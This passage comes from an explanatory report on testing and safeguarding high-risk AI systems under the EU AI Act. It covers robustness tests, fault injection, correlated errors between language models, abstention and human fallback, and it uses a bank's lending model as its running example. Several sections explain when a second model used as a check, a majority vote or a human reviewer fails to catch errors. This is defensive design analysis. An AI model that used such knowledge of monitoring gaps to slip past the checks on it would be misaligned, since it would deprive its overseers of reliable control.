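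Disturbances also occur together. For instance, a credit bureau may fail on the day applications peak. The draft requires providers to test each disturbance separately where possible, and then to test "meaningful combinations". Ten disturbances make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, so the provider will have to choose the most likely or most harmful combinations.

If the system fails, AESIA has the provider repeat the process from an earlier step until the system reaches its goal. Repeated tuning to the same tests would inflate the results, so the provider should set aside some cases, and ideally some types of disturbance, for a final test.

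### Corrupted and missing inputs

In the simplest robustness test, the developer runs cases with known outcomes through the system, changes the inputs in one controlled way, runs them again and compares the results. Repeating this with stronger and stronger changes shows whether performance declines gradually or collapses. The ISO/IEC draft suggests disturbances such as electrical noise in heart recordings, background noise in speech and worn-out sensors.

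The changes need to resemble what happens in practice. Suppose the bank's system catches 80% of defaulters with complete records and 50% of those with no employment history. If the bank deletes the histories of a random 10% of applicants, the system catches 77% of defaulters overall, which is within the tolerance. But people with irregular work may be both more likely to lack a history and more likely to default. If 30% of defaulters lack one, the system catches only 71% and fails the test.

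AESIA gives an example of handling missing data in a system that recommends employees for promotion. The system alerts staff to employees with less information on file than average. It also produces a second ranking, using estimates based on employees with complete records to fill the gaps. The provider could test both measures by deleting parts of complete records, then checking whether the alerts appear and how closely the second ranking matches the one produced before the deletions. The alert threshold looks too broad, since many employees will have less information on file than average even when nothing has gone wrong.

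The guide's other example is the system that detects false reports to the police. Its risk analysis found that certain words might cause it to classify a true report as false, so that nobody would investigate it properly. To test this, the provider selects equal numbers of true and false reports, makes new versions of each by randomly changing 5% of the words using a general list of Spanish words, and examines how much the system's output changes.

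Random changes are easy to make, but they are an inefficient way to find trigger words. If a single word in a report causes the wrong result, each new version has only a 5% chance of replacing it. Even with 20 versions, the provider would miss it 36% of the time. Deleting suspicious words one at a time, or inserting them into other reports, would be more direct.

Random changes can also alter the meaning of a report. If "stole" becomes "bought", the system might be right to change its answer. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) found that replacing words with synonyms harmed a language model's grading of students' answers more than typing or scanning errors did. But some synonyms changed the meaning or broke the grammar, which was a reason to mark those answers wrong. Developers should have people read a sample of the altered texts before counting every changed output as a failure.

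### Data from other places and periods

Corrupting existing data only covers changes that the developer thought of. To include unplanned changes, the developer can keep a whole region or year out of training, instead of a random sample, and test the system on that data. The bank could train its model on loans made up to the end of 2022 and test it on those made in 2023.

It can be hard to tell what caused a drop in performance, because the two sets of data may differ in several ways. Under the ISO/IEC draft, the main difference should be the one under test. This was difficult to achieve in the tuberculosis study, where the Chinese X-rays came from patients with confirmed tuberculosis, while the American X-rays were labelled for features associated with the disease. If the classifier did worse on the American images, the cause could be the patients, the equipment or the labels.

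Performance can also change because the mix of cases changes, even if the system treats each case as before. Suppose a speech recogniser gets 95% of words right for men and 85% for women. With equal numbers of each, it gets 90% right overall, but if four in five speakers are women, it gets 87%. The draft counts this as a robustness issue. A provider that has measured accuracy by group can predict such a change by reweighting its results, without collecting new data. Reweighting cannot predict changes within a group, such as borrowers under 25 defaulting more often after rents rise.

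### Metamorphic tests

Tests on corrupted or new data need cases with known outcomes, and the bank has none for the applicants it refused. A metamorphic test avoids this problem by comparing the system's outputs with each other. The developer changes an input in a way that should leave the output the same or move it in a known direction, and counts how often the system fails to respond as expected.

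For example, an applicant's estimated risk should not depend on the order in which she lists her two jobs, or on whether she gives her income per week or per month. Adding a missed payment to her record should not lower her estimated risk. If the bank reorders the jobs in 1,000 applications and 12 decisions change, the failure rate is 1.2%. The bank can include refused applicants in these tests, because it doesn't need to know whether they would have repaid.

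The ISO/IEC draft describes similar tests from CheckList, a method for testing language systems. One test swaps neighbouring letters and another adds random web addresses to social-media posts. Neither change should alter the output. A third test adds a positive phrase to a text. A system that judges whether texts are positive or negative should not then become much less confident that the text is positive.

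Metamorphic tests cannot show that a system is accurate, because a model that gives every applicant the same score would pass all the bank's tests. A test may also rely on a rule that seems obvious but is wrong, such as that a higher income should never raise an applicant's estimated risk. An income ten times higher than usual for the job may be a typing error or a lie, and a cautious system should query it.

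### Fault injection

In fault injection, developers deliberately break part of a system to see how the rest responds. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) includes it among the checks derived from Article 15 and recommends doing it in an environment that closely resembles the real one. The bank would first record how a test copy of its system normally behaves. It would then introduce one fault, check whether the system detects it and how it responds, remove the fault, and check that the system recovers.

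Some faults are obvious, such as a credit bureau that doesn't respond, but silent faults deserve more attention because the system receives values that look valid and may process them as usual. For example, the bureau might return last month's data or another person's record, or a payroll feed might switch from euros to cents. In linked systems, a developer can also inject an upstream change, such as the recalibrated risk scores in Schnurr's hospital example, and check whether the downstream alarms still work.

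The test should include people if the fallback plan relies on them. Under the ISO/IEC draft, a provider can achieve robustness by handing control to an operator. The provider can then test whether the system detects the conditions for a handover. The bank would also want to know whether its staff received the alert and how many applications they could process. The draft adds that moving a model to different hardware can change its numerical precision, so providers should check that the model still meets their thresholds afterwards.

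Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, used fault injection to test 15 language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models worked as agents, using software tools to carry out 165 general research and file-handling tasks from one benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from another. The researchers made tools time out, return errors or refuse access with a probability of 0.2. If each tool call fails independently at that rate, a task with ten calls has an 89% chance of at least one fault.

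Most of the models did almost as well with these faults as without them. This is encouraging, but the faults were mostly obvious, so an agent could respond by trying again. The result is weaker evidence about silent faults. The score was also relative: accuracy with faults divided by accuracy without them. An agent that falls from 40% to 38% therefore looks more robust (0.95) than one that falls from 90% to 81% (0.90), even though the second is far more useful during an outage.

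### Models with equal scores that behave differently

Training the same model twice on the same data usually produces two slightly different models, because training involves random choices such as the starting values of the parameters. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) found that such models can score equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere, so equal scores may not mean that either is safe to use. The paper calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that differ in this way.

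In one experiment, researchers trained an image classifier 50 times, changing only the random starting point. On ordinary images, average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points between versions. On heavily pixelated images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, 24 times as large. Most of the drop in accuracy was not due to underspecification, since pixelation lowered the average by 56 points, far more than the versions differed from one another. But accuracy on ordinary images gave almost no indication of which versions would be most accurate on pixelated ones.

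The same thing happened with models meant for hospitals. Ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set. Two of them had similar calibration on the familiar cameras but markedly different calibration on the new one. In another experiment, researchers trained 15 versions of a model that predicts kidney injury from hospital records. They then shifted the time of day in the records and removed some laboratory tests. Performance became worse on average and more variable. Between two versions that differed only in their random starting point, most of the predictions that flipped were for different patients or times.

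Underspecification can also affect fairness. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of a language model to rate how similar two sentences are. All matched human ratings about equally well, but the correlation between each version's gender associations for various jobs and the actual share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A company could therefore train a résumé screener that relies heavily on gender stereotypes when an equally accurate version would rely on them much less.

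Stress test results therefore apply only to the trained version that was tested. If the bank retrains its model every quarter, it should repeat the tests every quarter, even if the code and the accuracy haven't changed. It could also train several versions and choose the one that does best under stress, but D'Amour and colleagues found that performance on one stress test is often a poor guide to performance on another. The chosen version's score will also be partly luck, so the bank should measure it again on new data.

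### Current language models

Typing errors and changes in wording still affect capable language models. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in widely used benchmarks without changing the correct answers. A language model checked samples of the altered questions, and people checked some of those most likely to have changed meaning. Of the cases checked, 99.8% kept the essential information.

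The table shows the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points, across six multiple-choice benchmarks. For each type of change, the researchers counted only the variant that reduced accuracy the most.

| Model | Typing and spacing errors | Extra characters around the question | Rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
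| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

Romanou and colleagues conclude that the most capable models have much the same weakness as smaller ones. The table supports this for typing errors, but Llama, a small model, was far less robust to extra characters. GPT-5 might have done better if the researchers had let it reason for longer.

They also report that changes in the prompt account for up to half of the variance in a model's performance, but this share can be large even when wording affects few questions. Suppose a model always answers 96% of questions correctly and answers the other 4% correctly in half of their wordings. Its accuracy is 98%, so the total variance is 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196. The variance due to wording is 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01, or 51% of the total, although wording affects only one question in 25. For a high-risk system, the share of decisions that change with the wording is easier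 to interpret than the share of variance.

In the tests by Rabanser and colleagues, the latest models generally coped a little better with rephrased instructions than earlier ones, but models still differed more in how they handled rephrasing than in how they handled technical faults. Larger models were generally more robust in these tests, whereas *LANTERN* (2026) found no consistent advantage for them. The two studies used different disturbances. One of the most harmful in *LANTERN* was replacing the correct option in a multiple-choice question with "None of these". This makes the question harder, because the model has to rule out every other option, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean the model is fragile.

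Step-by-step reasoning does not always protect a model from errors in its input. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-4o, an older model, on 100 school mathematics problems. Asking it to write out its reasoning raised its accuracy from 42% to 90%, but accuracy fell to 70% when the problems contained swapped letters.

A provider can't directly compare such figures across studies. According to *perturber* (2026), a catalogue of 68 standard ways to alter text, researchers usually write their own software for each alteration, and small differences between these programs make the results incomparable. A provider that declares its résumé screener robust to typing errors should therefore state which errors it introduced and how many. It should also run the unaltered résumés twice. If 3% of decisions differ between those two runs and 5% differ when typing errors are added,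 the errors account for only about 2 percentage points. The provider should also report results by group, because applicants who write in a second language may make more of these errors.

### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose a system passes every one of n tests. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the probability of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find an upper limit for p with 95% confidence, we look for the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

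(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the bank can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. With 10,000 applications a month, that could still mean up to about 30 failures. One failure in the 1,000 tests would raise this upper limit to about 0.47%.

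Rare but serious failures need far more tests. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) examined how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. In a passage quoted by Smith (2018) in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, they start from a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

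The rule also assumes that the tests are independent, that they resemble real use and that the system stays the same. Robustness tests often break these assumptions. Altered versions of one application, like repeated runs of one résumé, may all succeed or fail together, in which case 20 versions of each of 50 applications count as only 50 independent tests, and the limit is about 6%. If the bank fixes a failure and continues testing, the earlier passes don't count towards the limit for the changed system.

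Fault injection can reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose credit bureau outages affect 1% of a bank's applications, and the system passes 1,000 independent tests with simulated outages. Its failure rate during outages is then below 0.3%, so outages cause failures in fewer than 0.003% of all applications. Showing this with ordinary applications would take 100,000 tests. The method only works if the bank knows how common outages are and simulates them realistically, and it doesn't test for faults the bank hasn't thought of.

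The ISO/IEC draft also describes simulations that steer towards rare failures. These can find failures that random tests would miss, but finding none does not prove that there are none. The draft also suggests that confident predictions are a sign of robustness, but this is weak evidence because a model can assign high confidence to a wrong prediction.

### Formal verification

Developers can use formal verification to try to prove that a property holds for every input in a defined range, including inputs nobody has tested. The second part of the ISO/IEC series covers this technique. In its draft, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2022), the developer describes the network and the requirement mathematically, then applies a method that yields a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

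A very small network can illustrate all three. Suppose it estimates an applicant's risk from two numbers between 0 and 1: the share of her income that goes on debt payments (x₁) and the share of her credit limit that she has used (x₂). The network has two neurons, h₁ and h₂:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

score = h₂ − h₁

The bank refuses applicants who score above 1. An applicant with x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4 has h₁ = 0.2 and h₂ = 1.0, so her score is 0.8 and the bank approves her. The bank wants to know whether small errors in her data could change this decision.

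Interval-bound propagation calculates the lowest and highest value each neuron can take. If each input could be wrong by up to 0.04, x₁ lies between 0.56 and 0.64 and x₂ between 0.36 and 0.44. The lowest possible h₁ is 0.56 − 0.44 = 0.12, and the highest possible h₂ is 0.64 + 0.44 = 1.08. The score therefore cannot exceed 1.08 − 0.12 = 0.96. This proves that no error of up to 0.04 in each input can make the bank refuse her.

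If the inputs could be wrong by up to 0.08, the same method gives a highest score of 1.16 − 0.04 = 1.12. This result is inconclusive because the method overestimates the score. It combines the highest h₂, which requires x₁ = 0.68, with the lowest h₁, which requires x₁ = 0.52, but x₁ cannot have both values at once. A more exact method would account for the fact that x₁ is always larger than x₂ in this range. The score is therefore 2 × x₂, which cannot exceed 0.96, so the decision is safe. With errors of up to 0.12, a counterexample exists. If x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.52, the score is 1.04 and the bank refuses her.

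Larger networks make this much harder. Intervals are quick to calculate, but the overestimates tend to grow from layer to layer until most results are inconclusive. Exact methods may have to consider whether each neuron's output is zero or positive. Two neurons have four combinations and 50 have more than a million billion, although good software can rule out many without checking each one. The ISO/IEC draft acknowledges that formal methods can scale poorly. Text is also difficult because developers can't express "all rewordings with the same meaning" as a range of numbers.

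The proof above is also local, so it covers only one applicant and others with very similar data. Proving the same for 10,000 past applicants would not cover the next one unless her data were close to one of theirs. If a model has 20 inputs between 0 and 1, and each proof allows an error of 0.04 either way in every input, 10,000 proofs cover about one part in 10¹⁸ of the possible inputs. Real applicants resemble each other, so the proofs would cover a much larger share of them, but the bank would have to measure how large.

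A global proof covers every valid input. According to the ISO/IEC draft, global properties are easier to define for inputs with a clear meaning, such as those of a system that prevents aircraft collisions, than for individual pixels. Credit data also have a clear meaning, so the bank might be able to prove that an additional missed payment never lowers anyone's estimated risk, or choose a type of model that guarantees it.

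AESIA's guide uses the word "formal" more loosely. In its false-report example, the provider builds a function based on word frequencies that gives the right answer for every report in a control group, then compares the AI system's predictions with the function's answers. The comparison may reveal mistakes, but agreement on the tested reports doesn't prove that the system will be right about others.

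Even a global proof usually covers only the model. It would not reveal that the bank's software replaces a missing credit record with a zero, because zero is a valid input. The bank would need fault injection to find this error.

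## When do redundancy and fallback plans reduce failures?

Testing can show that the bank's system mishandles an outage at the credit bureau, but it cannot prevent outages or find every mistake a model can make, so the provider also has to plan for faults that occur anyway. Article 15 suggests redundancy, but how much it helps depends on the fault. A second server helps when the first loses power, but not when both run a model that gives the wrong answer.

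### Copies, alternatives and simpler backups

The simplest kind of redundancy is duplicated hardware. If a server is down 1% of the time, the bank loses about 88 hours of service a year. With two servers that fail independently, it loses service only when both are down, which is 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. In an example from AESIA's guide, the provider of the system that detects false police reports runs it in data centres in different places, so police stations can still use it if one centre fails.

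Running extra copies of a model does not help when the model misjudges a report. All copies have the same parameters, so they give the same answer to the same input, apart from the small variations between runs described earlier. If the bank's model underestimates the risk of lending to seasonal workers, a second copy will too, and comparing their outputs will not reveal the error.

The bank could instead use models that differ in their training data, method or developer, and hope that they make different mistakes. Or it could keep a simpler backup, such as a page of lending rules. The rules would be less accurate than the model, but they would need less data and software, and staff could check them line by line.

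### Majority voting

Suppose three models each make the wrong decision with probability p, and the bank follows the majority. The majority is wrong if exactly two models are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or if all three are:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

If three models are each wrong 5% of the time and their mistakes are independent, their majority vote is wrong about 0.7% of the time. On 10,000 applications, that means about 73 wrong decisions instead of 500.

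Now suppose a fifth of each model's errors have a cause that affects all three, such as a wrong entry in the credit bureau's records. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. These shared errors make all three models wrong on 1% of applications. On the rest, each model is wrong independently about 4% of the time, so the vote is wrong on 3 × 0.04² − 2 × 0.04³, or about 0.5%. The total is about 1.5%, twice the earlier figure. Adding two more models would only lower it to about 1.1%, because voting can't correct an error that all the models share.

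Voting raises the error rate wherever the models are usually wrong. If each model misjudges 60% of the applicants in a small group, the formula gives an error rate of 65% for that group. The bank should therefore check the vote's accuracy for each group as well as overall.

### Programs written independently

Software engineers were using N-version programming to try to avoid common-cause failures long before language models existed. Several teams write the same program without contact, and the system uses the majority answer. Worn-out hardware parts tend to fail at different times, but *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that design faults in separately written programs won't necessarily cause failures at different times.

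In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption directly. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After every program had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran a million more.

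The programs were very reliable individually, and 23 of them were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests. Given their individual failure rates, independent failures would have coincided on only about 127 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Programmers who had never spoken to each other made the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson thought this happened because some parts of the problem were harder than others, not because the specification was flawed. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a line by measuring the angle they form, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer forgot one of these cases.

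Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the 200 tests. In the million tests that followed, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected. Many made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle that passes through three points where the specification required the smallest circle that contains them. Using different programming languages often made no difference. Of 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

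Voting still reduced the average number of failed tests, from 387 for single programs to 131 for majority votes of three. However, without one very bad program, which failed 10,469 tests, the single-program average would be 173. Voting was therefore much better at overriding one bad program than at removing mistakes that many programs shared. Knight and Leveson had been similarly cautious, concluding that the method may be less reliable than theory predicts, not that it never works.

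### Do different language models make different mistakes?

A company that buys language models from several vendors may still get models that make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would have given 33%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

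Kim and colleagues also found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had publicly stated any connection between them. Two products with different brand names may therefore use the same model.

When models make the same mistakes, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but majority voting provides no way to identify which one.

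*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimates how many independent votes a panel of models is worth. The formula is k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. For nine models from seven families, φ was 0.39, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation cannot raise the total above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

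The models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The panel's unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time. Some of these errors are debatable, because the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed. But a bank that automatically approved whatever nine models agreed on would be relying on far weaker evidence than it appeared to have.

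The form of the task also affects how much redundancy helps. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on mathematics problems. On 17 of the 330 problems (5.2%), every model was wrong, so no vote among them could be right more than 94.8% of the time, although a few of these could be mistakes in the answer key. For each multiple-choice science question, at least one model was right. When Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions, there were 10 that every model got wrong. Multiple-choice tests may therefore hide shared weaknesses, since in a large group some model is likely to guess correctly.

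Chen found that voting among three models of unequal quality usually did worse than the best of the three. When the models were about equally good, a group of different models was about 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the same number of answers from the single best model. The advantage was smaller and not statistically significant on a mathematics benchmark.

Predictions of future events may be especially hard to diversify. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically reported for human forecasters. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because when something unlikely happens, all good forecasters are wrong in the same direction. Similarly, if a reliable borrower loses her job because of an accident, three good lending models will all have misjudged her.

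Shared errors also affect applicants who try several companies. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each employer used a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. Even with 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had chosen applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the models' mistakes may explain only part of the difference.

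### Using a second model as a check

A second model can also check the first, with the bank passing any disagreement to a person. The danger is that both make the same mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability of this as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. Suppose one model clears 10% of would-be defaulters and the other clears 5%. If their errors are independent, both clear the same defaulter 0.5% of the time, and the check catches nine-tenths of the better model's mistakes. With a correlation of 0.3, both are wrong 2.5% of the time, so the check only catches about half. In the worst case, the weaker model repeats every mistake of the better one, and the check catches none.

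Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false statements, in some experiments reading the models' judgments from their internal activity instead of their text. With one such method, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs. A provider choosing a second model should therefore measure shared errors on its own cases instead of assuming that a model from a different family will make few of the same errors.

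They also suggest a check that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The provider gives both models a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both statements, they have made the same mistake. This gives a minimum rate of shared errors, but it misses cases where both models consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one.

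### How a system can recognise cases it should not decide

A fallback plan only works if something triggers it. The simplest trigger is an input check. The bank's software can reject a negative income, flag a monthly income that is 12 times the usual figure for the job, and refuse bureau data more than a day old. It should also record missing data as missing, not as zero. These checks are easy to explain and test, but they won't detect a plausible value that belongs to someone else.

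Even valid inputs can be unsuitable for an automatic decision. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes ambiguity from novelty. A loan application is ambiguous if similar applicants in the past sometimes repaid and sometimes defaulted. It is novel if it is unlike the training data, for example because the applicant's credit history is from a country the bank has never dealt with.

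Developers use out-of-distribution detection to find novel inputs. One method measures how far an input lies from the training examples in the model's internal representation. Another flags inputs on which the model has low confidence. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither method tests for novelty. A model learns only the features that help with its task, so a classifier for cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one or the other. Low confidence may just mean that a familiar case is ambiguous.

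In one experiment, they trained a classifier on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on images of dogs. Its training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, so its internal representations of the two overlapped. A distance-based detector had an AUC of 0.54 at separating the dogs from the familiar images, barely better than chance. Larger models and more training data did not remove the underlying problem. For the bank, checking directly whether the credit history comes from a known country would be more reliable than depending on the model to flag it as unfamiliar.

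Disagreement within an ensemble can also trigger a fallback. The bank could train five models from different random starting points and refer an application to staff if their risk estimates differ widely, for example from 4% to 15%. This detects cases where the training data supports several answers. It fails when all five models have learned the same wrong pattern, and Li and colleagues found that ensembles don't solve the problem of confident answers to unfamiliar inputs.

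### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's estimates into sets of possible outcomes, with a guarantee of how often the sets will contain the true outcome. It works with any model because it uses only the model's outputs and cases kept out of training.

Suppose the bank keeps 999 past loans for this calibration step. It scores each loan as 1 minus the probability the model assigned to what happened. For a loan with an estimated 10% risk of default, the score is 0.1 if the borrower repaid and 0.9 if she defaulted. The bank then sorts the scores. For a 95% guarantee, it takes the one in position (999 + 1) × 0.95, the 950th smallest. Suppose this score is 0.8.

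For each new applicant, the bank keeps every outcome with a score of 0.8 or less, which means the model gives it a probability of at least 20%. An applicant with an estimated default risk of 10% gets the set {repay}, and one with a risk of 85% gets {default}. An applicant with a risk of 40% gets both outcomes, so the bank passes her application to a person.

The guarantee assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that all orders of the 999 old cases and the new one were equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any position from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 950 smallest. This holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model will produce more sets that contain both outcomes.

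About 95% of applicants would repay, so the bank could satisfy the guarantee by predicting {repay} for everyone, without identifying any defaulters. To protect itself, it could calibrate on past defaulters alone. With 199 of them, it would use the 190th smallest score as its threshold, and at least 95% of future defaulters would then get a prediction set that includes default.

The guarantee also covers all applicants together, including those the system doesn't decide. Sets that contain both outcomes can't be wrong, so if they make up 20% of all sets, every error falls among the other 80%. An overall error rate of 5% could then mean an error rate of 5 / 80, or 6.25%, among the cases the system decides.

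Exchangeability often fails in practice, for example when a recession begins. Even without a recession, the bank's calibration loans differ from its applications because they cover only applicants it approved.

### How many cases should the system decide?

If the system abstains when it is unsure, the bank has to choose how often. The share of cases it decides is called its coverage. To set coverage at 80%, as Lenders and colleagues describe, a developer ranks held-out cases by the model's confidence and sets the threshold to exclude the lowest 20%.

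The table below uses invented figures for 10,000 applications, starting from the 1,050 mistakes the bank's system made in the earlier example. The last column assumes that staff misjudge 15% of the applications they receive.

| Share decided by the system | System's mistakes | Error rate on decided cases | Cases for staff | Total mistakes, including staff's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,050 | 10.5% | 0 | 1,050 |
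| 90% | 720 | 8% | 1,000 | 870 |
| 80% | 480 | 6% | 2,000 | 780 |
| 60% | 240 | 4% | 4,000 | 840 |

As the system decides fewer cases, its error rate on those cases keeps falling, but the total number of mistakes, including those made by staff, eventually rises. Staff do better than the system on the extra cases it passes on when its share drops from 90% to 80%, of which it would have misjudged 24%, but worse on those it passes on when its share drops from 80% to 60%, of which it would have misjudged only 12%. A provider that reports only the error rate on decided cases would make the last row look best.

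*Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) shows the same pattern in automated decisions. Withholding the 10% of cases with the lowest confidence raised the average F1 score across categories from 0.825 to 0.863. The paper warns that the two scores aren't directly comparable, because the second excludes those cases.

The bank can also set the threshold by cost. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) describes Chow's rule, which is to abstain when the expected cost of deciding is too high. Suppose, as before, that a default costs €5,000 and refusing a good applicant costs €500, and that a review costs €300, including the mistakes reviewers make. Approving an applicant with default risk p costs €5,000p on average, which exceeds €300 when p is above 6%. Refusing the applicant costs €500(1 − p) on average, which exceeds €300 when p is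 below 40%. The bank should therefore approve applicants below 6%, refuse those above 40% and review the rest. Reviews would never be worthwhile if they cost more than about €455 each.

Abstention can benefit some people more than others. Suppose the system is wrong about 10% of both older and younger applicants. If it has low confidence in most of its mistakes about older applicants but high confidence in most of its mistakes about younger ones, abstention might lower the error rate to 5% for older applicants and only 9% for younger ones. Both groups gain, but younger applicants now face more errors than older ones. Lenders and colleagues propose a method that also withholds predictions that look unfair compared with those for similar people, and gives reviewers the reasons. However, their method automatically reverses predictions that look both unfair and uncertain. For loan decisions,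 it would probably be safer to pass these to a person as well.

### What should happen to the other cases?

When the system can't or shouldn't decide, the bank has four main options:

| Fallback | At the bank | Works well when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based backup | Apply a page of lending rules | The service must continue without the model | Lower accuracy, and the rules go out of date |
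| Human reviewer | Pass the application to staff | Cases are unusual and can wait | Staff may defer to the system or have too little time |
| Restricted mode | Only approve loans under €2,000 | The fault affects some cases more than others | The system may still be wrong on the cases it keeps |
| Stop | Suspend all decisions | Waiting does little harm | People who need a decision don't get one |

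A provider can combine alerts with automatic shutdown. AESIA recommends that a system shut down automatically if nobody responds to its alerts within a time that the provider has judged safe. For a bank's lending system, that might be an hour, since few applicants need a loan the same afternoon. The fallback also has to avoid the original fault. If the model fails because of a fault at a credit bureau, fallback rules that depend on the same bureau will fail too. Fault injection can reveal this kind of shared dependency.

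### Reviewers who defer or run out of time

A reviewer who sees the system's recommendation first is not an independent check. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 45%.

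In terms of the earlier formula, the wrong suggestions made the doctors' errors correlate with the machine's. The bank could reduce this correlation in its own reviews by having staff record a judgment before they see the model's recommendation. It could also insert some applications with deliberately wrong recommendations and count how many of them staff correct. If staff correct only 10 out of 50, human review is catching about a fifth of such mistakes.

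Too many alerts cause a different kind of failure. In a 2006 review of research on computerised prescribing, van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of these alerts were unimportant, so overriding them was often correct, but doctors used to dismissing alerts can easily dismiss one that matters. Most of the first Epic sepsis model's alerts in Michigan were false, so it carried the same risk.

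Staff may also lack time. If the bank's system refers 2,000 applications a month and each takes 20 minutes to review, the bank needs about 670 hours of staff time a month, or four to five full-time employees. If the credit bureau then fails for one day and staff have to review all 500 of that day's applications, the team gets five days' work on top of a full workload, and cannot clear the backlog without overtime or extra staff. Under pressure, they may speed up and approve whatever the system suggests. A plan that relies on people should therefore set a maximum queue length and specify what happens when the queue is full.

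### A simple controller that can take over from a complex one

When a machine is moving, a person may be too slow to help. Engineers can instead pair a complex controller, which performs well but cannot be fully verified, with a simple one they have verified. A monitor lets the complex controller work as long as the simple one could still bring the machine to safety. The computer scientist Lui Sha described this pattern, often called the Simplex architecture, in 2001.

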